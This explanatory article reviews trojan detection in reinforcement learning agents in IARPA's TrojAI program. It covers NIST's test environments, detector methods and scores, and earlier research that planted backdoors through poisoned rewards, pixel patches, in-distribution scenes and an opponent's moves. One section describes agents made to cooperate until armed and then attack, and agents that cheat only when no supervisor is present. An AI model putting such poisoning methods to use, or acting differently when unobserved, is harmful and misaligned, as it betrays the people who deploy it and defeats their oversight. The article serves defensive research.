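# Detecting trojans in reinforcement learning agents in the IARPA TrojAI program

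## What a backdoored agent is and how TrojAI posed the problem

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it does what the attacker wanted. TrojAI (short for "Trojans in Artificial Intelligence") was a research program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, or IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA wanted software that could inspect a finished model and judge whether it held a trojan. It announced the program in February 2019 and began work in 2020. In 2022 it added a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and the removal of trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) is the program's final account.

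The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds, each with its own set of models. Most rounds concerned image classifiers, language models or cybersecurity tools. The *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists four rounds on reinforcement learning agents, two in the summer of 2023 and two in the autumn of 2024.

### Agents, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings (the environment) and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a number, the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the network's weights to raise the average total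 reward, in which later rewards usually count slightly less than immediate ones. Nobody labels the right action at any step, so the reward is the only signal of which actions are good, and an attacker can control what the policy learns by controlling the reward.

Formally, an environment is a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$ of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the reward function, the possible observations, the probability of each observation, and the discount on later rewards. To plant a trojan, the attacker trains the policy partly in this environment and partly in an altered copy of it. The altered copy commonly allows extra observations that contain the trigger, and it seems always to need a different reward function. For their grid environments in *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) ran ten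 copies in parallel, eight clean and two poisoned, and trained on all ten with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm. The trained policy's normal and malicious behaviours share one set of weights, and nothing in the file identifies the malicious part.

### What the buyer can see

In TrojAI's threat model, an organisation has paid a contractor for an agent or downloaded one. It has the finished network but did not observe the training, and it wants automated tools to help it decide whether to deploy the agent.

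For the attack to work, according to IARPA, the attacker should be able to produce the trigger where the model operates, and the trigger must be rare enough in normal use that nobody notices the odd behaviour beforehand. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. A strange pattern of pixels never appears by accident, but to use it the attacker may have to alter the signal between the sensor and the network, which is unrealistic on most systems. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, proposed using in-distribution triggers instead, which are made of things that can occur naturally in the environment. The attacker only has to arrange the scene to set one off, but the same scene might also occur by chance, for instance during the buyer's own testing.

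NIST narrowed the problem in three ways. It excluded human analysts, who might spot a trojan by watching the test models run, because the program sought automated detection. It set aside backdoors built into a network's architecture, because a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published design. It also tried to release only competent models, because a badly trained model makes consistent mistakes that look a lot like a trojan. Reese and colleagues write that such false positives were a major issue throughout the program. High accuracy criteria reduced this confusion but also made the test somewhat easier than checking a real purchase, where the agent may be clean but badly trained.

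### Four small worlds

*TrojDRL* (2019), by Panagiota Kiourti and colleagues, had already shown that agents could carry backdoors by training trojans into agents that play Atari games. Its triggers were patches of pixels, much like those in the image trojans the TrojAI evaluation team was already making, so the team looked for something different. It built three environments on MiniGrid, a library of simple grid puzzles, and one on a physics simulator.

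In **LavaWorld**, the simplest environment, the agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid and must reach a green square in the bottom-right. A line of lava with one gap crosses the grid, and stepping into lava ends the episode. The agent can go forward, turn left or turn right. It observes only the 7×7 block of squares in front of it, as a 7×7×3 array that gives each square one number for what is there, one for state information and one for colour.

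The reward for reaching the goal at step $t$, in an episode of at most $T$ steps, is

$$R = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{T}$$

and every other outcome earns 0. An agent that gets there at step 20 of 100 earns 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. One that dawdles until step 80 earns 0.28.

The trigger rescales or shifts the whole array by replacing each observation $o$ with $ao + b$ (modulo 256). For a given agent, the team either added a constant between 20 and 200 or multiplied by a whole number between 10 and 24. Natural values run only from 0 to 10, so the grid could not produce a shifted array. Of the four triggers, only this one is out-of-distribution, and in practice it would require tampering with the agent's input.

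The agent should walk into the lava when the trigger is present, but the published formula for the altered reward contains an error. Reese and colleagues give the reward as $1 - R$ whenever the trigger is present and $R$ is above zero. Taken literally, this gives the agent 0.18 for reaching the goal at step 20, 0.72 for reaching it at step 80, and nothing for entering lava, where $R$ is zero. It would train the agent to reach the goal slowly rather than enter the lava. However, their accompanying text describes a positive, discounted reward for entering lava, and Ashcraft and colleagues, who print the same formula, add that the reward for reaching the goal is 0 under the trigger. The test results are consistent with these descriptions. In triggered episodes, the backdoored agents entered lava 98% of the time and earned 0.94 or 0.95 on average, which could not happen if entering lava gave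 no reward.

Neither team gives the formula for the lava reward, but it presumably uses the same discount, so entering lava at step 20 of 100 would earn 0.82. The average rewards are consistent with this. With the 250-step limit used in training, they correspond to about 20 steps to reach the goal on a clean run and about ten to reach lava on a triggered run.

**Randomized LavaWorld** scatters ten lava squares at random over an 11×11 grid. Almost any small cluster of lava can occur by chance, so a particular cluster can serve as an in-distribution trigger. TrojAI used a cross made of one lava square and four more directly above, below, left and right of it. Once the agent has observed the cross, the altered reward is given only for stepping into one of the cross's five squares. This reward lasts until the episode ends, even if the cross drops out of view. The team placed the cross in or near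 the agent's field of view during training, because normal behavior would have been correct for an agent that reached the goal without seeing it. Training began with an easier stage on a 7×7 grid with five lava squares and no trigger.

These agents have no memory, even though the reward outlasts the trigger. Their networks act only on the current observation, so the agents can respond to the cross only while some of it is in view.

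**Colorful Memory** requires the agent to remember an object. The agent starts in a small room containing a green ball or a green key, then goes down a corridor that ends with a ball on one side and a key on the other. It must go to the object that matches the one in the room, which it can no longer see. Each wall square takes one of six colours at random in each episode, and the trigger is a specific colouring of certain squares. The main version uses nine squares at the far end of the corridor, which allows $6^9$ = 10,077,696 patterns. Another uses three squares in the starting room (216 patterns), and a combined version uses all twelve (about 2.2 billion). A backdoored agent that has seen its trigger pattern should go to the wrong object. The coloured squares are out of sight by the time it turns towards either object, so it has to remember the trigger as well as the object from the room.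 Reese and colleagues concede that the task tests memory only weakly, since a single change to what the agent remembers is enough to solve it.

Early backdoored agents often misbehaved when the walls only resembled the trigger. The team therefore replaced half of the clean environments with near misses, in which a few squares of the pattern had the wrong colour, and rewarded normal behaviour there. This made the trojan more selective. It presumably also made the trigger harder to find, because similar patterns would no longer provoke partial reactions that could guide a search.

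In **Modified Safety Gymnasium**, a three-wheeled robot car drives around a simulated floor instead of a grid, trying to reach a green circle without touching a red one while teal blocks move at random. The car uses simulated lidar to sense the direction and distance of each type of object all around it. To create the trigger, the attacker controls some of the blocks so that they stay beside or behind the car. Ashcraft and colleagues used two such blocks in their experiments, each held at a distance of 0.5 from the car and at a fixed angle to its heading. The altered reward swaps the roles of the two circles, including the small bonuses for progress towards the correct one, so the car learns to drive towards the red one.

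Whether this trigger counts as in-distribution is debatable, and Ashcraft and colleagues consider both sides. Two randomly moving blocks could well be on either side of the car for an instant, but it is almost impossible that they would stay there for a whole drive. Ashcraft and colleagues answer that the networks in these experiments take in one observation at a time, so the improbability of the sequence doesn't matter. This is a fair defence of the label, but it also means that the trigger is just a single observation to the policy. In three of the four environments, then, one well-chosen observation contains everything the backdoored policy needs. Colorful Memory is the only one where the trojan depends on what the agent saw earlier.

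The networks are small. The LavaWorld agents used two designs. One had three convolutional layers of 16, 32 and 64 channels, followed by separate layers for choosing actions (the actor) and estimating future reward (the critic). The other had only fully connected layers, with 32 units in each actor and critic layer. Training ran for at most 5 million observations, but usually stopped sooner, once a clean agent succeeded in 98% of test episodes. A backdoored agent had to exceed 98% on the normal task and 95% on the triggered one. Colorful Memory needed recurrent layers, which pass information from one step to the next, and training took hundreds of millions of observations.

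The table lists the network types from Ashcraft and colleagues and the number of agents in each round from Reese and colleagues. The average file size is calculated from Reese and colleagues' totals.

| Round | Trigger | Networks | Training / test / holdout agents | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | Rescaled or shifted observation | Convolutional or fully connected | 238 / 238 / 238 | 0.3 MB |
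| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | Cross of five lava squares | Convolutional or fully connected, with wider layers | 222 / 296 / 296 | 69 MB |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | Colours of wall squares | Convolutional plus two recurrent layers of 64 or 256 units | 48 / 48 / 48 | 33 MB |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | Blocks that flank or tail the car | Fully connected, two or three layers of 181 or 256 units | 80 / 80 / 80 | 1 MB |

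For comparison, the language models in the program's later rounds had up to 9 billion parameters.

### How a round worked

NIST published the training agents so that the contracted research teams, which the program called performers, and anyone else who wanted to enter could build detectors on them. It kept the test and holdout agents private. Teams submitted each detector to NIST as a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs. Under the rules on NIST's *Submission* page, the container runs on a virtual machine with no network connection, receives one model at a time, and must return the probability that the model is poisoned. If it runs out of time, NIST records a probability of 0.5. NIST also suppresses the container's logs during the real test to prevent leaks about the hidden models.

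Teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours. As on any leaderboard that allows repeated submissions, a team could keep adjusting its detector until the test score rose, without the detector getting better in general. The holdout agents were included to catch this. After the first image round, NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) announced that several teams had also met the success criteria on the holdout models, and described this as a sign that they had not collectively overfitted to the test set.

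Over the years NIST deliberately provided fewer example models. The first image round had 1,000 training models, while some later rounds had only one clean model and one poisoned one. For Randomized LavaWorld, Majurski (2023) told participants in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* that they would start with one example model and receive more when scores stopped improving. A new leaderboard column showed which release of the training data had been available to each submission, which matters when comparing scores from that round. Even so, by the end of each reinforcement learning round, participants had received dozens or hundreds of example agents made by the same team in the same environment as the hidden ones, whereas a real buyer would probably have none.

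The scoring changed too. NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, a penalty on the stated probabilities. If a detector gives probability $p$ that a model is trojaned, and $y$ is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, the penalty is

$$-\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

averaged over all the models. Answering 0.5 every time scores about 0.69, and lower is better. The penalty climbs steeply for confident mistakes: calling a clean agent trojaned with probability 0.9 costs 2.3, with 0.99 it costs 4.6, and with 1.0 the cost is infinite. Teams learned to clip their answers away from 0 and 1, and spent a good deal of time tuning probabilities when they could have been improving detection.

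So the program moved to ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, NIST sweeps a cut-off from 0 to 1 and, at each setting, plots the share of trojaned models the detector correctly flags against the share of clean models it wrongly flags. The area under the curve equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

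The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a detector gives two trojaned agents scores of 0.4 and 0.3, and two clean agents 0.2 and 0.1. It ranks both trojaned agents above both clean ones, so its ROC-AUC is 1.0. But its cross-entropy is 0.61, hardly better than guessing, and anyone using a cut-off of 0.5 would accept both trojaned agents as clean. ROC-AUC is the better measure of whether a detector has found a real difference between the two groups, which is what the program wanted to know. However, a buyer with one agent and one score still needs a cut-off, which ROC-AUC doesn't provide.

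NIST's *Results* page cautions that a cross-entropy score describes a detector's performance on the specific dataset tested, not its quality in general. The same caution applies to the metric that replaced cross-entropy. Testing on the LavaWorld test agents was also blind only until 27 August 2025, when NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* data release put them online. A detector built since then may have been developed using those agents.

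## Experiments that planted backdoors in agents

By the time NIST opened its first round on reinforcement learning agents, researchers had spent four years planting backdoors in such agents to learn what was possible. A detector has to find any backdoor that these methods can plant. The experiments from 2019 to 2021 introduced the main kinds of trigger, from a patch of pixels to the behaviour of an opponent. Those experiments have since been superseded by attacks that need less access to the training and have worked on physical robots.

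### A patch on an Atari screen

*TrojDRL* planted backdoors in agents playing six games: Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The trigger was a 3×3 patch in the top-left corner of the screen. The experimenters occasionally showed the patch during training and changed the reward that came with it, keeping it within the normal range so that no single reward looked odd. The agent learned to respond to the patch with one particular action in the targeted variant and with random actions in the untargeted one.

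The targeted attack needed 20,000 poisoned observations out of 80 million, or 0.025%, and the triggered agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time. The untargeted attack needed more poisoned observations (80,000 for Crazy Climber). In Breakout, the experimenters kept the patch on screen until the agent lost a life. Backdoored agents lost it after 20 to 26 steps on average, roughly the time between two hits of the ball, while a normal agent lasted 723 steps. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 steps and the normal one 613, so testing without the patch would not have distinguished them.

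The experimenters then considered three defences from image classification. They rejected one, spectral signatures, without testing it, because it requires the training data and correct answers for retraining, and reinforcement learning has no correct answers. They tried activation clustering, which groups a network's internal responses to see whether it produces the same output for two different reasons. It failed, partly because the agent had several reasons for picking the target action even on clean screens.

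The third, Neural Cleanse, needs only the model. For each possible output, it searches for a small patch that forces the network to give that output. On the targeted Breakout agent, it recovered something close to the real patch. On the untargeted agent, it produced four different patterns, one for each action in the game, and missed the trigger. The abstract of *TrojDRL* concludes that existing defences are not effective in reinforcement learning. This is too strong, because running Neural Cleanse on the targeted agent would have revealed the patch.

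### One glimpse that changes the goal

A backdoor can stay active after its trigger disappears. Shortly before *TrojDRL* appeared, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, trained an agent to cross a grid full of holes while observing only the squares next to it. The agent used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that learns what information to keep from one step to the next. Once the trigger had appeared for a single step, the agent headed for the attacker's destination instead of the user's. On a 19×19 grid with 19 holes, it reached the user's destination in 96.2% of runs without the trigger and the attacker's in 99.4% of runs with it.

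Yang and colleagues also looked for where the agent stored the change. They recorded its memory units over 350 runs with the trigger and 350 without. The values of some units jumped when the trigger appeared and stayed at the new level, a pattern they never saw in a clean agent. When they altered such units by hand, the agent switched destinations but still avoided the holes, so a few values inside the network apparently held its goal.

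The backdoor was also easy to set off by accident. The agent moved to the attacker's destination with no trigger present when it was placed on an empty 23×23 grid, a layout not used in its training.

### From altered inputs to natural scenes

The TrojAI evaluation team began with a simple trigger of its own. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) trained an agent to play Atari Boxing by reading the clock, the scores and the two boxers' positions from the game's memory. The trigger added 100 to each value (modulo 256), and the reward's sign was reversed when the trigger was present. The agent averaged +52.22 over 100 clean games and −62.69 over 100 triggered ones. The reversed reward trained it to lose by as much as possible, though an agent that simply stopped trying would presumably lose too.

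Ashcraft and Karra repeated the Boxing result with other altered inputs and then moved to in-distribution triggers, which are more realistic because they need no tampering with the agent's inputs. In Breakout, such a trigger might be a certain combination of ball position, speed and direction. Their main demonstration used a forerunner of NIST's lava environments that had a "river" of lava and an extra line of three lava squares. When the two formed a cross or a T, the agent was meant to step into the pattern. It reached the goal in 97 of 100 clean episodes and entered the pattern in 94 of 100 triggered ones.

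They suggested that in-distribution triggers would be harder to detect, because most detection methods look for anomalies and a natural scene is not one. They did not run a detector to test this hypothesis. Later experiments by Ashcraft and colleagues in four environments found that these triggers can take extra effort to plant, but that finding does not show whether they are harder to detect.

### An opponent's moves as the trigger

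In a two-player game, the attacker can be the other player. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used four physics-based contests between simulated bodies. Two were versions of Run to Goal, a race to opposite finish lines, one between four-legged "ants" and one between humanoids. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker, and in Sumo each humanoid tries to knock the other over. The trigger was the opponent standing still briefly, after which the victim was supposed to lose.

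The victim has to remember the trigger after it ends, but an LSTM's memory fades. It therefore has to lose before it forgets. An ant that just stands still gets in its opponent's way and delays the defeat, so Wang and colleagues first trained a separate policy to lose as quickly as possible. They then trained the victim to imitate a normal player until the trigger appeared and the fast-losing policy afterwards.

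The table gives the victim's win rates over 1,000 games per condition. The last column gives the win rates after the victim was retrained on 1,000 normal episodes to try to remove the backdoor.

| Game | Wins without trigger | Wins with trigger | Wins with trigger after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
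| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

The trigger cut the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, but it did not always make the victim lose more often. Wang and colleagues write that the loss rate rose by 4 to 33 points, yet their results for the humanoid race show it falling from 52.2% to 20.8%, because 69.3% of triggered games ended in a tie.

Retraining helped in three games and made the fourth worse. Another 500 passes over the data changed the win rates by no more than about one point. Wang and colleagues suspect that the victim never unlearned how to lose because the trigger hardly ever occurs in normal play. That seems right, and it would apply to any rare trigger, because training on clean behaviour does little to change what the network does in situations the training never reaches. Wang and colleagues left detection to future work. A year later, *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which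 proposed a defence, described their attack as the only effective backdoor attack known for competitive games.

TrojAI's work with groups of agents was brief. In the game Pursuit, four pursuers try to surround an evader. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one pursuer to stop a step short, and report only that it often did so. Any competent team gets to within a step of success, so this agent seems closer to one that sabotages its team in ordinary play than to one with a rarely triggered backdoor. Reese and colleagues worried that a group of agents might spread a malicious behaviour among its members, which would make it harder to identify, but other obligations cut the work short.

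### Attempts at a treacherous turn

The evaluation team also tried to produce hidden behaviour without planting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that cooperates with people until it is strong enough to pursue its own objectives. In *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) used a small grid game in which an agent earns hearts by delivering gems to a shopkeeper, but can also shoot the shopkeeper and take hearts from a machine. For the first 100 steps, the agent's bow misses half the time, and a miss leaves it much worse off. It then receives a bow that never misses, so the best plan is to cooperate first and attack later.

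The programmer Michaël Trazzi had earlier produced this turn with tabular Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. His agent had memorised one exact sequence of moves and failed if its starting position changed. The team never produced the turn with deep reinforcement learning, even after randomising the layout and rewarding attacks more than gem deliveries. Once an agent had learned to deliver gems, it stopped exploring and never discovered the alternative.

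Planting the behaviour was much easier. The team used the perfect bow as a trigger and either trained the agent on clean and poisoned copies of the game in parallel or had it imitate a scripted expert. The agents behaved as intended in 97% to 100% of episodes when they started with the bow, and in every episode when they never got it. When they received it partway through, they had to show both behaviours in one episode, and they did so correctly 75% to 89% of the time.

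A second environment, Absent Supervisor, offers a forbidden shortcut that earns a penalty only if a supervisor is present. The team again reports no natural turn, but it produced agents that cheated only when unsupervised, with 100% accuracy, by giving the supervisor a 50% chance of being present in each episode. Planting is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning in this case, since the reward already favoured the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. The failures in the shopkeeper game are also weak evidence about more capable systems, because those agents seem to have missed the turn through poor exploration.

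### Attacks since 2025

Newer attacks have mostly reduced what the attacker needs. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported a 100% attack success rate in several environments under strict limits on how far the attacker could change rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), Rathbun, Lin and colleagues described an attacker who supplies only the simulator in which the victim trains an agent, and who can neither see nor change the rewards. The attack succeeded 92% to 99% of the time in three simulated robot tasks and 98% to nearly 100% in four Atari games. The team then ran poisoned policies on physical robots. One robot accelerated into a collision at a crossing, and another turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrated printable triggers on a real wheeled robot. In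 *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues showed that an attacker can also plant a backdoor after training.

The victim's training choices also affect how strong a backdoor is. *Angel or Demon*, a 2026 study, tested 14,664 combinations of attacks and techniques for keeping a network able to learn. It found that only one of these techniques strengthened backdoors and the others weakened them.

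These attacks are easier to carry out but not necessarily harder to find. The simulator attack of Rathbun and colleagues trains the agent to take one fixed action as soon as the trigger appears, and the normal environment cannot produce that trigger. The attack resembles the 2019 Atari patch in both respects.

### Why a trigger spread over time should be hard to find

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026), another defence, calls triggers like the ones in BACKDOORL stealthy because a defender has to recognise subtle patterns over many steps. The evidence for this view is uneven, and none of the experiments above ran a detector against a sequential trigger.

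One argument is that a trojan in an agent may have no fixed target for a detector to test. A detector for image classifiers can test each class in turn by measuring how easily a patch forces the classifier to output it. But a trojan that makes an agent lose may use every action the agent has, and a robot with continuous controls has no list of actions to test. The experimental support for this argument is limited to one tool on one game. Neural Cleanse found the targeted Breakout trojan but missed the untargeted one. Both triggers were fixed patches, so the lack of a target probably explains the miss.

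Then there is the number of possible sequences, which grows exponentially with length. With $k$ actions and $n$ steps there are $k^n$ sequences, so an opponent with 5 actions has

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

ways to play 10 steps. A defender who could test a thousand a second would need less than three hours. For 20 steps, the same defender would need about 3,000 years. The humanoids in BACKDOORL have 17 joints, and even with just three settings per joint there would be 129 million possible actions at each step.

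The attack experiments do not show how hard it is to find a trigger in practice. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes a defender who tries every possible trigger in turn and needs an exact match. The trigger in BACKDOORL was standing still, which is among the first things anyone would try. The grid agent of Yang and colleagues switched goals after sequences that its makers never intended as triggers, so a search might succeed without finding the intended one. A detector that works from the weights doesn't need to search for the trigger.

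There is better evidence for backdoors that use hidden state. Yang and colleagues demonstrated that a recurrent agent can look normal, receive a normal observation and still act maliciously because of something it saw earlier. They traced this behavior to particular memory units and proposed monitoring those units during operation. They also suggested that a backdoor might detectably change the distribution of the network's weights. However, they cautioned that a clean agent might sometimes need long-lasting memory changes too, for instance to make a long U-turn out of a dead end.

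Researchers have proposed, but not demonstrated, long delays between trigger and harm. Yang and colleagues compared the trigger to a virus with an incubation period, since the agent might behave normally until it faced a critical decision, but the agent they built changed course after the trigger and stayed on the new course. Wang and colleagues made their victim agent fail quickly because they doubted its memory would last.

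Bad play caused by a backdoor is easier to mistake for ordinary failure in some tasks than in others. An agent that normally reaches its goal 98% of the time is conspicuous when it suddenly walks into lava. In the ant race, the backdoored agent lost 45.0% of its games without the trigger and 73.8% with it, so a single loss is only about 1.6 times as likely when the trigger has appeared. A defender who found the trigger sequence by chance would have to replay it many times to know that it had any effect.

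## Detector results on NIST's withheld agents

The best-documented detectors from TrojAI's reinforcement learning rounds compare an agent with labelled examples, some clean and some trojaned, and estimate which group it belongs to. Some use the network's weights, and others use its responses to ordinary observations. Because none of them searches for a trigger, the number of trigger sequences an attacker could choose from doesn't affect them.

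### Reading the weights

Weight analysis reduces a network's parameters to a list of features and trains an ordinary classifier on them. The performer team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) started with the minimum, maximum, mean, spread, skew and several norms (measures of overall size) of the weights in each layer, or in each channel within a layer. It also treated layers as matrices and computed their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The team then trained a standard classifier, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), on NIST's labelled agents to identify trojans from combinations of these features.

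For each new agent, the detector computes the same features and returns a probability. It is fast because it never runs the agent. Reese and colleagues report that ICSI's detector finished the LavaWorld round in 616 seconds, or under three seconds per agent. Another performer, SRI International, instead used 100-bin histograms of the weights and eigenvalues and scored 0.98 on the same round.

It is less clear why this works. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested whether trojaned networks have larger weights, as one might expect because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. On one of TrojAI's image rounds, the average norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that they distinguished the two no better than chance. But a random forest given the norm of each layer's weights separately was right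 64% of the time, so the norms were informative only in combination. Huster and colleagues admit that they had no strong justification for why these features should help.

They then tried the raw weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide each tensor (an array of weights, usually one or two per layer) by its standard deviation. If all the models started from the same pretrained model, subtract that model's weights first.
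2. Train a small classifier on each tensor alone, and keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from trojaned models held out of the training.
3. Score every weight in those tensors by how well it separates the two groups on its own, and keep the best 1,000.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,000 weights by a learned coefficient, adds them up and converts the total into a probability.

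The score in the third step is

$$\sigma_k = \left|\mathrm{AUC}_k - 0.5\right|$$

where $\mathrm{AUC}_k$ is the ROC-AUC of a detector that looks only at weight $k$. A value of 0.1 is as useful as 0.9, because it means the weight is reliably lower in trojaned models.

All this assumes that the weight at a given position has the same function in every model. That shouldn't be true of networks trained from random starting weights, because hidden units can swap places without changing what the network computes. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the values within each tensor, which discards their positions. On a separate benchmark of image classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one type of network and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another.

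TrojAI's agents also started from random weights, but sorting barely changed the detector's scores. It scored 1.00 on LavaWorld with or without sorting, and on Randomized LavaWorld it scored 0.89 without sorting and 0.87 with it. The classifier presumably used some difference that doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units.

One possible explanation is the length of training. Trojaned agents had to pass two tests instead of one, and Ashcraft and colleagues found that in-distribution triggers can be harder to learn, so the trojaned agents may have trained for longer. Longer training tends to change the overall size of a network's weights. If that explains part of the score, the detector is partly detecting long training, and a buyer who trusted it would reject clean agents that happened to train slowly. Clean agents trained for as long as the trojaned ones would be a fair control.

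### Measuring the agent's responses

SRI's other method runs the agent, but only on clean observations. Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for oddities in how a policy evaluates what it observes when it chooses an action. The detector lets the agent act in its normal environment and collects the observations along the way. For each observation $o$, it then computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that measure how much each output would change if each input changed slightly:

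$$J(o) = \frac{\partial\,(\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_k, V)}{\partial o}$$

Here $\ell_1$ to $\ell_k$ are the network's scores for its $k$ actions, and $V$ is its estimate of future reward. A LavaWorld agent has 147 input numbers, three action scores and one value estimate, which gives 588 derivatives per observation. The detector also uses the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread across the actions. A second neural network, trained on labelled agents, takes the results for all the observations, in any order, and returns a probability that the agent is trojaned.

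The trigger's effects can appear in this procedure even though the trigger never does, because a trojaned agent has learned that entering lava is sometimes rewarded and uses the same weights whether or not the trigger is present. Reese and colleagues illustrate this with a clean agent and a trojaned agent in the same position. Some inputs weigh against moving into the lava in the clean agent, but none do in the trojaned one.

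This method scored 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld, with no tuning for the second environment. Acharya and colleagues also report that it transfers to modified network architectures. This is the best evidence from these agents that a detector found something more general than features specific to one dataset.

"Universal" is still too strong a word for it, because the two environments share an observation format, a goal and a harmful act. A detector that had learned to spot agents that don't avoid lava enough would work in both, but would be useless on a robot car that drives to the wrong circle. The published account also doesn't make clear whether "no tuning" means that SRI reused the trained classifier or only the method for building it.

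### The scores

The table gives ROC-AUC unless the row says otherwise. The scores by method for the two lava rounds come from Reese and colleagues and from Huster and colleagues. The averages come from Reese and colleagues' later analysis of the submissions, which leaves out LavaWorld.

| | LavaWorld | Randomized LavaWorld | Colorful Memory | Safety Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI weight statistics | 0.99 | 0.95 | – | – |
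| Linear weights, unsorted | 1.00 | 0.89 | – | – |
| Jacobians | 0.99 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Average of qualifying detectors | – | 0.989 | 0.947 | 0.950 |
| Their average cross-entropy | – | 0.300 | 0.391 | 0.294 |
| Qualifying detectors | – | 19 | 17 | 8 |
| Agents in the analysis | – | 296 | 48 | 80 |

These scores are high, but the averages include only detectors that qualified. To qualify, a detector needed a cross-entropy below 0.5 and a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, and it had to return an answer for more than half of the models, so the average ROC-AUC could not fall below 0.85. On Randomized LavaWorld, the unsorted linear detector had a high enough ROC-AUC, at 0.89, but its cross-entropy of 0.69, the same as answering 0.5 every time, would have disqualified it. The detectors that did qualify were often versions of one another. Two teams submitted 14 of the 17 for Colorful Memory, and one team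 submitted five of the eight for Safety Gymnasium.

Detectors that ranked agents well did not always produce usable probabilities. On Randomized LavaWorld, six detectors from the contractor Perspecta had an average ROC-AUC of 0.999, so they separated trojaned from clean agents almost perfectly. But their average cross-entropy was 0.448, the same as a detector would get by always giving the right answer a probability of only 0.64. Someone who read their output as the chance of a trojan would have been badly misled. Another team's five detectors ranked agents equally well with a cross-entropy of 0.128, so the problem can be fixed, at least with plenty of labelled agents to calibrate on.

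Colorful Memory is the most relevant environment for triggers that unfold over time, because its agents have to remember the trigger after it goes out of view. Its average score was slightly lower than those of the other two environments, and the best team scored 0.981. Evidently, a detector can identify a trojan that relies on memory without finding the sequence that activates it.

The gap between 0.947 and 0.989 is weak evidence that memory made detection harder. Participants had 48 labelled agents to learn from in this round, compared with 222 for Randomized LavaWorld, and Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50. The test set also had only 48 agents. If half of them were trojaned, a detector that ranked one trojaned agent below all the clean ones but made no other errors would score 0.958.

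### Which agents fooled the detectors

Reese and colleagues also tried to find out what made an agent hard to classify. For each qualifying detector, they trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about an agent's properties, to predict the detector's behaviour. On Randomized LavaWorld, the trees had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100%) of only 53%, and the team drew no conclusions from them.

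The trees for Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium scored 97% and 100%, but the team put no limit on their size and scored them on the same dataset it had used to build them. A large enough tree can memorise 80 agents, so these scores are less reassuring than they look. The counts behind the analysis are more informative and work out to 87% correct verdicts on Colorful Memory and 90% on Safety Gymnasium. An average ROC-AUC of about 0.95 therefore still meant one mistake in every eight to ten verdicts.

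Some of these mistakes involved the same few agents. In Colorful Memory, only 5 of 17 detectors (29%) gave the correct verdict for one pattern of wall colours, which apparently belonged to a single agent. The stated margin of error is 22 percentage points, but the real uncertainty is larger because most of the 17 detectors came from two teams and probably made similar mistakes. Three other patterns had success rates between 53% and 59%. It is more likely that a few agents happened to end up with weights or responses typical of the wrong group than that certain colours hide a trojan better.

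Detectors were also less accurate on the 16 agents with no trigger pattern listed for the end of the corridor (77%, against 92% for the rest). The difference could be related to memory, since agents with their trigger in the starting room would have to remember it for longer, but the analysis doesn't separate such agents from any clean ones in the group.

Better agents were harder to classify. The table compares the share of correct verdicts on either side of the cut-offs that the trees picked.

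| Property of the agent | Below the cut-off | At or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful Memory: average reward without the trigger (0.915) | 95% | 85% |
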